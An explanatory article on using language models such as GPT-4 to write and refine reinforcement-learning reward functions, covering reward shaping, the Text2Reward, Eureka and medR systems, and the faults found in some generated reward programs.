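# Reward functions written by language models: what human feedback adds and what state information they need

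## Reward functions and why a language model might write them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and a rule called the reward function returns a number. Training adjusts the agent to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. Someone therefore has to write a reward function that gives the highest total to the behaviour they want, which is hard even for specialists working on toy problems. Since 2023, researchers have been using large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, to write reward functions as short Python programs and revise them when the results are poor.

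### A robot arm and two cubes

When a robot arm has to put one cube on top of another, the state is everything true of the scene at a given moment: the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, how far open the gripper is, and the position and orientation of both cubes. An action is one command to the motors. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network, and is what training changes. The reward function takes the state and the action, and sometimes the next state, and returns a number. A rollout is one recorded run of the policy.

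Training aims at the total over a rollout, not at any single number, and it usually counts later rewards for less. The discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ is typically a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 50 adds about 0.61 to the return, and the same reward at step 200 adds about 0.13, so a quick success beats a slow one. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects a batch of rollouts, makes the actions that did better than expected more likely, and limits how far the policy can shift in one update.

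The arm rarely has access to the whole state. It receives an observation, which is the part of the state that its sensors measure, possibly with noise. A camera over the table shows the cubes until the gripper blocks its view, and it never shows how slippery they are. A problem is partially observable when the observations leave out relevant parts of the state. A simulator stores the full state in memory, whether or not the agent receives it.

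### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

The most faithful reward for the arm is 1 when the cube rests on the other cube and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, and it is very hard to learn from. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on using a language model to write reward code, describes the stacking task as reaching the cube, grasping it, placing it on the other one, and letting go so that it stays still. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, so it will almost never complete these steps in order. Until it does, every rollout scores 0, whether the arm nearly stacks the cube or never reaches it.

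A dense reward also scores intermediate steps, giving some reward for bringing the gripper closer to the cube, more for holding it, and still more for lifting it over the target. Adding rewards like these to guide learning is called reward shaping, which works but also causes many problems.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives the example of a bicycle on a track with four positions in a row and a goal after the last. Every move along the track has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move along the track, so a forward move now earns 2 while a backward move still earns −1. Riding straight to the goal from the far end earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Rolling forward and back again earns 1, and the bicycle can repeat this without limit,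 so without discounting it earns more than the direct ride after 107 round trips.

Whether discounting fixes the design depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, rocking for ever is worth about 51 and the direct ride about 103, so the best policy finishes. At γ = 0.999, rocking is worth about 501 and the ride about 106, so the best policy rocks for ever.

The slides quote a very similar published experiment from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. An arm that earns a bonus for every grasp can likewise collect the bonus repeatedly by dropping the cube and grasping it again.

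The repair is to take the bonus back whenever the agent undoes its progress. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough estimate of how promising that state is. Then add to each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential rises by 3 at each position on the bicycle track and there is no discounting, a forward move still gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, but a backward move now gives −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip totals −2, the same as without the hint.

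The same cancellation works on any route in any task. Over a rollout, the discounted shaping rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. In the sum, the middle terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and a term for the last state, which is zero if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the method in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) and traced some well-known shaping bugs to bonuses that lack this form. An ordinary bonus isn't cancelled by a later term, so its total depends on what the agent does and can change how the policies rank.

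The theorem's usefulness is limited in two ways. First, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the zero-potential rule also applies to episodes that the simulator cuts off after a fixed number of steps, which is easy to forget. Second, the theorem covers what the agent eventually learns, not how fast it learns. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent on a 25-by-25 grid using what should be the ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. When the agent's initial action-value estimates were all 1 or all −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With initial estimates of 0, it converged fast, though its performance took longer to settle. Using the ideal potential is also somewhat circular, because knowing the true value of every state already leaves little to learn.

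### The reward design problem

If the reward used in training can differ from what the designer wants, the two need separate names. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system that has the language model GPT-4 write and revise reward code, use a definition that goes back to Singh and colleagues in 2010. A reward design problem consists of:

- a world M, meaning the states, the actions and the rules by which actions change states;
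- a set of reward functions to choose from;
- a training algorithm A, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy trained on it in M;
- a fitness function F, which takes a finished policy and returns a score for how well it really does the task.

The problem is to find the reward function R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy trained on R and F is a fitness function that scores the policy regardless of how much reward it collected. (The literature also uses F for shaping rewards, but from here on it means fitness.) The rocking bicycle collects a high total on its own reward but would score zero on a fitness function that checks for arrival.

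Someone has to supply F, because solving the problem does not produce it. Ma and colleagues took theirs from the benchmarks they used, and for the two-handed manipulation tasks it was a success-or-failure check. Xie and colleagues had no expert-written reward to compare with for walking and jumping tasks, so they watched the rollout videos and agreed on which ones counted as successes. F is easy to write for stacking cubes, but writing it is most of the difficulty for a task like tidying the kitchen without annoying anyone.

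People sometimes train directly on F, but F is often sparse, and in the general definition the designer can only query it by submitting a policy and getting back a score.

How good a reward function is also depends on the training algorithm and its settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, thirst returns at random, and fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by fitness, once with the discount factor γ set to 0.99 and once with it set to 0.8. The correlation between the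 two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one of the functions, agents averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 fed steps over all of training at γ = 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8.

### How people write rewards

People usually design a reward function by guessing one, training an agent with it, watching what the agent does and editing the function. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners reported using manual trial and error and 89% said that their rewards were suboptimal. People often cite both numbers to argue for automating this work. The numbers come from an appendix by Booth and colleagues, who surveyed 24 people at two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function within the past year.

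The 92% figure is reliable because 22 of the 24 respondents had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward. The 89% figure is less reliable. The nearest question asked whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, not how they rated their own reward function. Four people answered no, so at most 20 of 24 (83%) can have answered yes. Respondents could tick several versions of yes, and those options received 31 of the 35 ticks, or 89%, so the figure is probably a share of ticks, not people. Still, most of these practitioners had seen a trained agent do badly, and seven had seen one exploit a loophole in the reward.

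The survey had only 24 respondents, and a second study in the same paper is more informative because it tested what people do. Thirty people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. All but one shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. The best policy under the final reward function did the task properly for 25 of the 30 participants when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) had written a reward function that failed to encode a very simple task.

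Booth and colleagues blame the habit of rating each situation by how good it seems and using the ratings as rewards, which 83% of participants did. One participant gave 1 for fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. Each rating looks sensible alone, but the agent collects 0.3 at every step it is hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. This participant knew the subject and still made the same mistake as in the bicycle example. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

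### Three jobs for a language model

Much of this work consists of writing a short program, checking the result and revising the program, which is the kind of task language models are good at. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) adds a reason specific to robots. People describe the outcome they want, such as "stand up", but motors need torques, which rarely appear in the text that language models learn from. A reward function is close enough to language for a model to write and precise enough for an optimiser to use. None of this shows that a model will avoid the drinking-for-ever mistake, and someone still has to supply F.

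Researchers have put the model to work in three different places.

*Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) uses the language model itself as the reward function. Before training, the user writes one prompt that either describes the desired behaviour or gives a few examples of it. During training, GPT-3 evaluates the agent's behaviour against the prompt, and its evaluation becomes the reward. The test cases were the Ultimatum Game (one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses), two-player matrix games, and a negotiation task in which the user specified a bargaining style. These tasks suit the method because words can describe almost everything that happens in them. A robot arm is a worse fit because somebody would first have to turn its movements into text. Yu and colleagues also object that the approach needs a large number of model queries during training.

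**Filling in a template.** Yu and colleagues fix the form of the reward in advance as a weighted sum of penalties,

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)).

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ, nᵢ turns that gap into a non-negative penalty, and wᵢ is the weight. To make a robot raise its body, r is its current height minus the desired height ψ. People write the list of possible terms, and GPT-4 chooses the targets and weights. It first describes the motion in structured English, then translates the description into code that sets these parameters. The system uses model predictive control rather than reinforcement learning. The controller replans a short sequence of actions at every control step, so a user sees the result at once and can ask for changes. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, against 50% for a baseline in which the model called ready-made robot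 skills.

The model can specify only what the list contains. When Xie and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning, it could not handle objects such as an office chair, because its terms treated an object as a single point, while a chair's shape takes a cloud of surface points to describe.

**Writing free-form code.** The model writes the whole function, as in Text2Reward and Eureka. For the stacking arm, it might compute the distance from gripper to cube, switch to a different term once the gripper has hold of the cube, and subtract a penalty for jerky motion. Nobody has to list the terms beforehand, and the finished program runs at every step of training without calling the model again. A person can also read the code and see what it rewards. But free-form code is not guaranteed to work. The example that Ma and colleagues print is a weighted sum of two bonuses and a penalty,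 not a difference of potentials, so the 1999 theorem does not apply to it, and the only way to find out whether it works is to train a policy and score it on F. The code also has to name its inputs, and it can use only the variables that the environment exposes.

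## How a task description becomes reward code

Before a language model can write reward code, someone has to describe what the environment contains. This description takes up most of the prompt, while the task instruction is usually a sentence or two. Methods differ most in how they describe the environment.

### One generation step

Xie and colleagues print the full prompt they gave GPT-4 for the cube-stacking arm. It first describes the robot, a Franka Panda arm, and the action format, seven numbers between −1 and 1. It then lists what a reward for handling objects usually contains: the distance from the gripper to the object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal, a penalty on large actions, and any other constraints the task implies.

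The prompt next describes the environment to the model as Python classes with no working code. The top class has two cubes, the half-width of a cube (0.02 metres) and a robot. The robot has a gripper pose, joint angles and speeds, and a function, `check_grasp`, that returns whether the gripper is holding a given object. Each cube has a pose, a velocity and a function, `check_static`, that returns whether it is still. Types and short comments specify that a position is three numbers and an orientation is a quaternion, which is four numbers encoding a rotation.

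After the skeleton, the prompt provides helper functions for calculating with poses and quaternions, and a tip that a staged reward, written with nested if-else statements, can make training more stable. It then gives the task, which is to pick up cube A and place it on cube B. The task is complete when A rests on B, A is still, and the gripper has let go. GPT-4 has to explain the task step by step and then write one function that takes the action and returns the reward.

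The prompt can also include a worked example. The system keeps a library of instructions paired with reward code that is known to work, finds the instruction closest in meaning to the new one, and adds that pair to the prompt. Xie and colleagues call this few-shot generation, and they call generation without an example zero-shot. They removed the expert's code for the task at hand from the library so the model could not copy it.

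One of the programs that GPT-4 returned for stacking first checks for success, and if the cube is in place, still and released, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns

r = [1 − tanh(5d)] + g + g · [1 − tanh(5e)],

where d is the distance in metres from gripper to cube A, e is the distance from cube A to its place on top of B, and g is 1 if the gripper is holding the cube and 0 if not. The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1, so each bracket is 1 at zero distance and fades as the distance grows. With the gripper 10 centimetres from the cube, the reward is 0.54. With the cube in the gripper and 10 centimetres from its place, it is about 2.54. The last term counts only after a grasp, which is what makes the reward staged. Even so, the arm that trained on this program stacked the cube and never let go, until a person's comments led to a repair.

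In the last step, the system runs the code and, if it crashes, sends the error message back to GPT-4, which tries again until the program runs. To see which errors this check removes, Xie and colleagues switched it off and read 100 zero-shot and 100 few-shot programs by hand. They found errors in 13 of the zero-shot programs and 10 of the few-shot ones. Only three in each set were mistakes of syntax or array shape. Most of the others were mistakes about the environment, in which the program used an attribute that belonged to a different class (six and four) or one that did not exist (three and two). With the check switched on, the error rate fell from about 10% to near zero. The check establishes only that a program runs, not that it rewards the right behaviour.

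### Who describes the environment

In Text2Reward, the experts who built the environment write the class skeleton. They can reuse most of it across tasks, so each new task takes little work, but the skeleton already reflects their judgment about what matters. For example, detecting a firm grasp is one of the harder parts of stacking, and check_grasp reduces it to one line. The checklist and the tip about stages also draw on people's experience designing rewards.

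GPT-4 probably also copied some reward weights from its few-shot examples. For the task of moving a cube to a target position, GPT-4's few-shot program gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, while the expert's program gives 5 and 1. For lifting a cube, the expert's program gives 2.25 and 0.25, while GPT-4's few-shot program gives 5 and 1. Most likely, the system retrieved each task's expert code as the example for the other. Xie and colleagues instead take the difference in the first task as a sign that the model can tune the weights of a reward.

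Ma and colleagues use neither the skeleton nor the examples. Eureka's prompt contains source code from the environment. A script copies only the function that computes the agent's observations, which keeps the prompt short and hides the simulator's internals. The prompt also contains general instructions. The function must return the total reward and the value of each component, it may help to wrap components in exponentials, and "under no circumstance" may the model introduce new input variables.

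Giving the model the observation code takes the least work for each new task, but somebody had to write that code, usually with the task in mind. In one environment, a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible. Its observation code already computes the torso's velocity, how upright the body is and the angle to the target. It also stores the negative distance to the target, divided by the length of a time step, for both the current and the previous step. Subtracting the previous value from the current one gives the speed towards the target, which is very nearly the fitness function. GPT-4 still has to identify this calculation, but that is much easier than starting from raw joint angles.

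A language model doesn't strictly need neatly separated state variables to write a reward. Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka on a humanoid from another simulator, where the observation is one array of 376 numbers and a long comment written by people explains what each entry means. After its usual search over many candidate programs, Eureka's best reward produced a running speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official human-written reward.

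People also write the task descriptions, not always carefully. Ma and colleagues used the official wording where they could, but the benchmark's descriptions of its four door tasks swap opening and closing. DoorOpenInward, for instance, is described as closing an open door. The model receives both the name and the description without being told which is right.

Yu and colleagues' Language to Rewards system fills in a fixed list of reward terms, and its prompts include none of the environment's code. GPT-4 first describes the motion by filling in a form with blanks for numbers, choices from a list and optional lines. It then writes the code, using a sample answer, some rules and a short list of functions that each set one term of the reward. When Yu and colleagues skipped the form and asked directly for code to open a drawer, GPT-4 often included a reward for the drawer being open but left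 out one for moving the hand to the handle.

Somebody has to write the form, the list of functions and the code behind each function, and Yu and colleagues needed a new form for each type of robot. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the system as a baseline for Eureka, they wrote a form and a set of functions for each of nine environments, and another form and set of functions to cover 20 tasks with two robot hands. The form for the two hands already contains part of a solution, because it has a line for whether one object should be close to or far from another and an optional line for how far to open a pair of scissors.

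The reward programs can also be too crude. For pouring from a kettle into a bucket, GPT-4's finished program consists of six calls to the same function, each of which draws two things together, such as the right palm and the kettle's handle, or the kettle's spout and the bucket's handle. One call draws together the handles of the kettle and the bucket, which doesn't help with pouring. Policies trained with this program succeeded 7% of the time.

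The weakness comes partly from the form of the reward, regardless of who writes it. Yu and colleagues note that their design does not support rewards that change over time, so a term cannot switch on after a grasp. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by deleting every if-else statement from experts' reward functions, which left a plain sum of terms. The stripped versions did about as well as GPT-4's zero-shot code on lifting a cube, moving a cube and turning a tap. They failed on three harder tasks, even though experts had chosen every term.

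### Reading a generated program

Free-form code avoids that limit, and reading it can expose mistakes. Ma and colleagues print one program in which a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. They show the first draft and later edits together. With the edits in place, the reward is

total = 0.5 · exp(−T·e) + 0.3 · exp(−10·d) − 0.2 · p,

where e is the rotation error, d is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and p is a penalty on the object's speed of rotation. T is a "temperature", which sets how steeply the reward falls as the error grows. It was 20 in the draft and 30 after an edit.

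Suppose that the rotation error is 0.1, the nearest fingertip is 0.05 from the object, and the object is turning too slowly for a penalty. With T at 20, the rotation term is exp(−2) = 0.135 and the distance term is exp(−0.5) = 0.607, so

total = 0.5 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 0.607 ≈ 0.25.

With T at 30, the total is about 0.21. Most of it comes from the fingertip term, because a rotation error of 0.1 is large. The code computes this error as half the distance between 1 and the dot product of the object's and target's quaternions. An error of 0.1 therefore means a dot product of 0.8, which is a rotation of about 74 degrees away from the target.

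The code for the penalty is wrong, or at least it does not do what its name suggests. Up to a speed of 0.5 it is zero. Above that it is

p = exp(−5 · (speed − 0.5)),

which shrinks as the speed rises. At a speed of 0.6 the penalty is about 0.61, and the total in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.13. At 1.5 the penalty is 0.007, and the total is back to 0.25. An object spinning at three times the threshold costs the policy almost nothing, while one just over the threshold costs it half its reward. Replacing the exponential with 1 minus the exponential would give a penalty that grows with speed.

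Ma and colleagues present this term as an example of a new component that the model added during refinement, and they do not comment on its direction. The policy may have done well anyway, because the fitness function for turning an object to a target counts successful turns in a row, and spinning quickly could help with that. A good score would therefore not expose the fault. Anyone who trusted the variable's name, angular_velocity_penalty, would wrongly believe that the reward discouraged fast spinning, and that mistake could matter a great deal on a real hand.

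The program has other problems that take a minute or two to find. In the first draft, the distance reward was the distance itself, so the policy earned more by keeping its fingers away from the object. A later edit replaced this with the exponential. The distance term also uses only the nearest fingertip, so one finger touching the object earns as much as five. A quaternion and its negative encode the same orientation, but the code treats them as opposites, so a perfectly aligned object can get the largest possible error if the simulator stores its quaternion with the opposite sign.

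Text2Reward's code has similar faults. Its zero-shot program for opening a cabinet door adds 1 to the reward at every step when the handle isn't moving, even if the door hasn't been opened yet.

A person reading reward code is much more likely to catch a wrong sign than a wrong weight. The code doesn't show whether 0.5 and 0.3 are good weights, and the effect of a reward also depends on the training algorithm and its settings, as Booth and colleagues found with their grid world.

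### What first drafts achieved in 2023

Despite such faults, GPT-4's programs did well without any human comments. Xie and colleagues used 17 simulated manipulation tasks, ten from the MetaWorld benchmark and seven from ManiSkill2. Both benchmarks include reward functions that experts wrote and tuned. They trained policies on the generated code and on the expert code, then compared the learning curves, averaged over five random seeds. On 13 of the 17 tasks, the generated code was comparable to the expert code or better, both in final success rate and in how quickly training reached it. On four, it was better on at least one of these measures.

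The comparison put the generated code at a disadvantage, because Xie and colleagues tuned the training algorithm's settings to get the best results from the expert rewards, then used the same settings for GPT-4's code. It also helped the generated code, because the prompts for some of the ManiSkill2 programs included an expert's solution to a related task. These examples clearly improved the programs for pushing a swivel chair, but GPT-4 did better without one on turning a tap. Two open models of the time, Llama 2 and Code Llama, did worse than GPT-4 on most of the MetaWorld tasks. All three models are now very old, so these results show how the method performed at the start, not what current models can do.

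Xie and colleagues also tried six movements that had no expert reward, three for a one-legged hopper and three for a four-legged "ant". They ran each trained policy 100 times.

| Robot | Behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Move forward | 100% |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99% |
| Hopper | Back flip | 100% |
| Ant | Move forward | 94% |
| Ant | Lie down | 98% |
| Ant | Wave a leg | 95% |

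The researchers determined these rates by judging the videos themselves. Their verdicts are probably reliable for moving forward but harder to accept for the back flip, because the reward code doesn't distinguish a back flip from a front flip or from a foot waving quickly. The code rewards the speed at which the foot joint turns, in either direction, and adds the robot's forward speed. It subtracts 100 whenever the top of the robot drops below a height of 1.25 or certain joints bend the wrong way. The policy may have done 100 back flips, but its reward doesn't readily explain why it would, and the only evidence that it did is the judgement of the people who built the system.

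### Code from a list of features

More recent work covers tasks where no benchmark supplies a clean environment or an expert reward. *ERFSL*, a two-page abstract by Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), used GPT-4o to design rewards for several underwater vehicles collecting data from sensors. The user gives requirements for safety, performance and energy, and the model writes one reward component for each. A second prompt checks each component separately, and one correction per component was enough to fix the code. The model then proposes five sets of weights before any training. Over five trials, it needed an average of 0.4 more rounds of weight adjustment to meet all the requirements, so in most trials one of the first five sets was already good enough.

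When the description of the environment is incomplete, ERFSL also lets the model make up the variable it needs and ask the user to supply it. Eureka's prompt forbids making up variables, and Text2Reward counts it as an error. Asking is clearly better if a user is there to answer and someone can measure the quantity, but ERFSL's abstract does not report how often the model asked or whether it asked for the right things.

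In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can write reward functions for intensive care from a bare list of features. Their policies choose drug doses for sepsis, ventilator settings, and the intensity of dialysis, using hospital records of 7,501, 2,168 and 857 patients respectively. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns only from recorded decisions, because nobody can let an untrained policy experiment on patients. It also means that researchers can't spot a bad reward function by watching the policy act, as they can with a robot.

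For their simplest baseline, they gave GPT-5 or Qwen3-Max only the task description and the list of available features and asked for a reward function in a single pass. Their own system, medR, adds a good deal of structure. A model first picks the most relevant features, using statistics on how often each is missing and how it correlates with death and with treatment. It does this several times and keeps the features that win a majority, and clinicians check the result. The model then has to write a reward of the form

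R = γΦ(s′, t+1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a).

Φ is a potential, as in the bicycle example, and here it estimates the patient's health. C is the cost of treatment a, weighted by λ. The potential is a weighted sum over the chosen features, and each feature's contribution shrinks as its last measurement gets older. In the program for sepsis, blood pressure scores highest at 75 mmHg, and a reading from six hours ago counts 37% as much as a fresh one. The whole potential halves every 48 hours, which discourages long stays. The system generates several such programs and selects one by how well its rewards track survival, up-to-date measurements and economical treatment in the records.

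Potentials are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only when they are added to a reward that already defines the task. medR has no such reward, so Φ and C define the task, and a mistake in either changes what the policy learns to do.

Xu and colleagues compared policies by estimating how each would have scored on the recorded patients, giving more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled the policy's choices. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

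| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the clinicians' own decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Handwritten, survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Handwritten, changes in condition | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Handwritten, both combined | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| One pass, GPT-5 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| One pass, Qwen3-Max | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
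| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

In this table, medR has the best score in every column, and Xu and colleagues call the one-pass results "consistently suboptimal". But the one-pass programs mostly score in the same range as the handwritten rewards, which is respectable for such a sparse prompt. Xu and colleagues report that medR improves on the clinicians' scores by 77%, 67% and 60%. By the same calculation, the better of the two one-pass programs improves on them by 72%, 61% and 54%. The dialysis figures are too uncertain to rank the methods. The clearest weakness of a single pass is that it is unreliable. On sepsis, two strong models given the same prompt wrote programs that scored 13.5 points apart.

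These scores don't show that patients would do better. They come from a reward function written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so a high score means that the treatments favored by one model's reward function also score well under another's. Xu and colleagues also measured how often each policy chose what the clinicians had chosen for patients who survived. On sepsis, the one-pass programs and medR both did so just under 28% of the time. On the dialysis dose, medR with GPT-4 reached 66% and the one-pass programs 54%. Agreement with clinicians is some reassurance that a policy's choices are not reckless, but it cannot show that they improve on the clinicians' choices.

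The sample programs that Xu and colleagues print also show why the execution check is needed. All three would crash as printed, even though the prompt prohibits undefined variables and functions. The sepsis and ventilation programs call an undefined function for rescaling measurements, and the dialysis program multiplies by a variable that it never sets. The experiments needed working code, so the most likely cause is careless editing for publication.

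## Automatic refinement from training statistics

In automatic refinement, the system trains a policy with the reward code, measures the result, and sends the measurements back to the language model with a request for better code. Most later systems follow the method that Ma and colleagues used in Eureka (2023) but change one part of it.

### Eureka's search

A search starts with a task description, the environment's observation code, a language model and the fitness function F. It then repeats four steps:

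1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, each independently from the same prompt.
2. The system trains a policy on every program that runs, and scores each policy with F.
3. It takes the program with the highest score in the batch and summarises how training went in a text called a reward reflection.
4. It adds that program and its reflection to the prompt and asks GPT-4 for improved versions, which become the next batch of 16.

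After five batches, the search returns the best-scoring program from all five. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task and kept the best result, because a search that starts from a poor idea may never find a better one.

Writing 16 programs at once makes it unlikely that every program will crash. If each program independently had a 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in about one of every 65,000 batches. A batch also gives the search more options, since programs written from the same prompt can perform very differently. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of these systems, reports one Eureka batch of eight programs for a button-pressing task. All eight ran, but the success rates of the policies they trained ranged from 0% to 89%.

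To save space, the prompt keeps only the winning program from the latest batch and the reflection on that program. The fourth batch therefore builds on the third even if the third was worse than the second, but the search still returns the best program from any batch.

Each search consists of five batches of 16, for up to 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches on each of 29 tasks, which adds up to as many as 400 runs per task and 11,600 in total. This is practical only with very fast simulation. They used Isaac Gym, which simulates many copies of a robot in parallel on graphics processors and can speed up policy learning by up to a thousand times. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors, so it finished a training run at least every 18 minutes on average. If each run took ten hours and they ran one after another, the search would take more than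 a month.

### What a reward reflection contains

The fitness score measures how well a policy did but doesn't identify which part of the reward caused a poor result, so Eureka's programs must return each component's value as well as the total. During training, the system records these values, the fitness score and the episode length at about ten evenly spaced points. The reflection lists them, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each.

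One program for the running humanoid adds two components, the exponential of the robot's forward speed and the exponential of its torso height. These are some of the numbers in the reflection:

| Quantity | First record | Fifth record | Last record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed component | 1.05 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| Posture component | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Fitness F | −0.05 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Episode length | 31.94 | 128.38 | 136.41 |

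After the numbers, the prompt contains some general advice. If the success rate is always near zero, the model must rewrite the whole reward function. If a component hardly changes, training cannot optimise it as written, so the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model must rescale it. The model must analyse every component before writing any new code.

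GPT-4 replied that the posture component had little effect because its values were almost constant. It divided the speed by 5 before taking the exponential, divided the height by 10, and added a penalty for large actions. The best fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

Dividing the speed makes sense, since that component had grown to more than 60 times the size of the other. Dividing the height does not fix the problem that GPT-4 had identified, because it makes the posture component even flatter. Heights that used to give values from 3.02 to 3.33 now give values from about 1.12 to 1.13. The component may not have needed fixing, since a component also stays constant when the policy satisfies it from the start, and the numbers in a reflection don't show whether that is the reason.

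Another example shows how hard it is to credit an improvement to a particular edit. A robot hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations, and the first program rewarded the hand only for keeping the rotation error small. GPT-4 kept this component and added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 5 units. Like the spin penalty discussed earlier, this penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from 1 just above the threshold to less than 0.01 at a speed of 5.5. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The penalty may have helped in that narrow range, but each program gets only one training run during the search, so the higher score may be due to chance.

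### The 2023 results

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's reward functions with the benchmarks' own, which the researchers who designed the tasks had written. They trained five new policies on each final reward to reduce the effect of chance. They report that Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks", with a mean normalised improvement of 52%.

The 83% corresponds to 24 of the 29 tasks: all nine from Isaac Gym, which cover many kinds of robot, and 15 of the 20 that use two robot hands. In the detailed results, these are the tasks on which Eureka exceeds the human reward or is on par with it, so the figure includes ties. The 52% comes from a score that places each result relative to two others,

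score = (Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on F. A score of 1 matches the human reward. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues raised scores below 0 to 0 and cut scores above 3 to 3. The cap matters because one reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98 and would have pulled up the average by itself. The floor works the other way, by hiding how far a reward fell below training on F alone. The 52% is therefore an average of capped ratios and does not mean that the robots succeeded 52% more often.

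The comparison was partly biased against Eureka because the training algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards. Ma and colleagues suspect that this is why learning was less smooth with Eureka's rewards. I would not give this bias too much weight, though.

 The search also chose its programs by how well they worked under those settings, so they suited the winners too.

Eureka's larger advantage was that it could score up to 400 programs per task with F and keep the best, while each human reward was a single fixed program. On both benchmarks, Eureka's first batch did worse on average than the human rewards, and only later batches overtook them. The results show that GPT-4 can beat an expert's finished reward when it can search through many programs using a reliable score, but they don't show that its first attempt is better than an expert's reward.

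Two ablations, tests that remove one part of a system, help show where the improvement comes from. In one, the reflection contained only the fitness scores recorded during training, without the component values. The average normalised score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger falls on the more complex robots. The component values therefore helped GPT-4 even when it already had the score history.

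The other ablation sampled 32 first attempts and kept the best, with no refinement. This takes as much training as two batches of Eureka, and it did worse than Eureka on both benchmarks after the same amount of training. The result supports refinement over sampling more first attempts at that budget, but it doesn't show how 80 first attempts would compare with the full search.

Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's rewards also differed from the human ones. The two were mostly weakly correlated during training, and the correlations were weaker on harder tasks. Some were negative, which they take as evidence that Eureka can discover design principles that run against human intuition. One of their examples, again for turning an object in a robot hand, looks more like a lucky accident. Its rotation term is 1 both when the object is aligned and when it is half a turn away. The term rises to 1.65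 for an aligned object only if the simulator stores the orientation with the opposite sign. The reward still beat the human one, with a normalised score of 1.45.

The most striking demonstration was a simulated hand that spins a pen. Eureka first found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and the researchers trained a policy on it. They then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row. Policies trained only on the first stage, or on the spin from scratch, could not complete one spin. The result therefore depended on the researchers' decision to split the task in two as well as on the reward.

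### Checking a reward before training on it

Most of Eureka's computation goes into training policies on reward programs that it then discards. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that writes one program at a time and tries to reject bad ones before training.

The first program always goes to training, which produces a set of recorded rollouts, some successful and some not. When the model revises the program, CARD uses the new version to calculate what each old rollout would have earned. A good reward should give more to the successes. In its strict form, the test is

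min r̄(success) > max r̄(failure), where r̄ = (1/T) Σ γᵗrₜ

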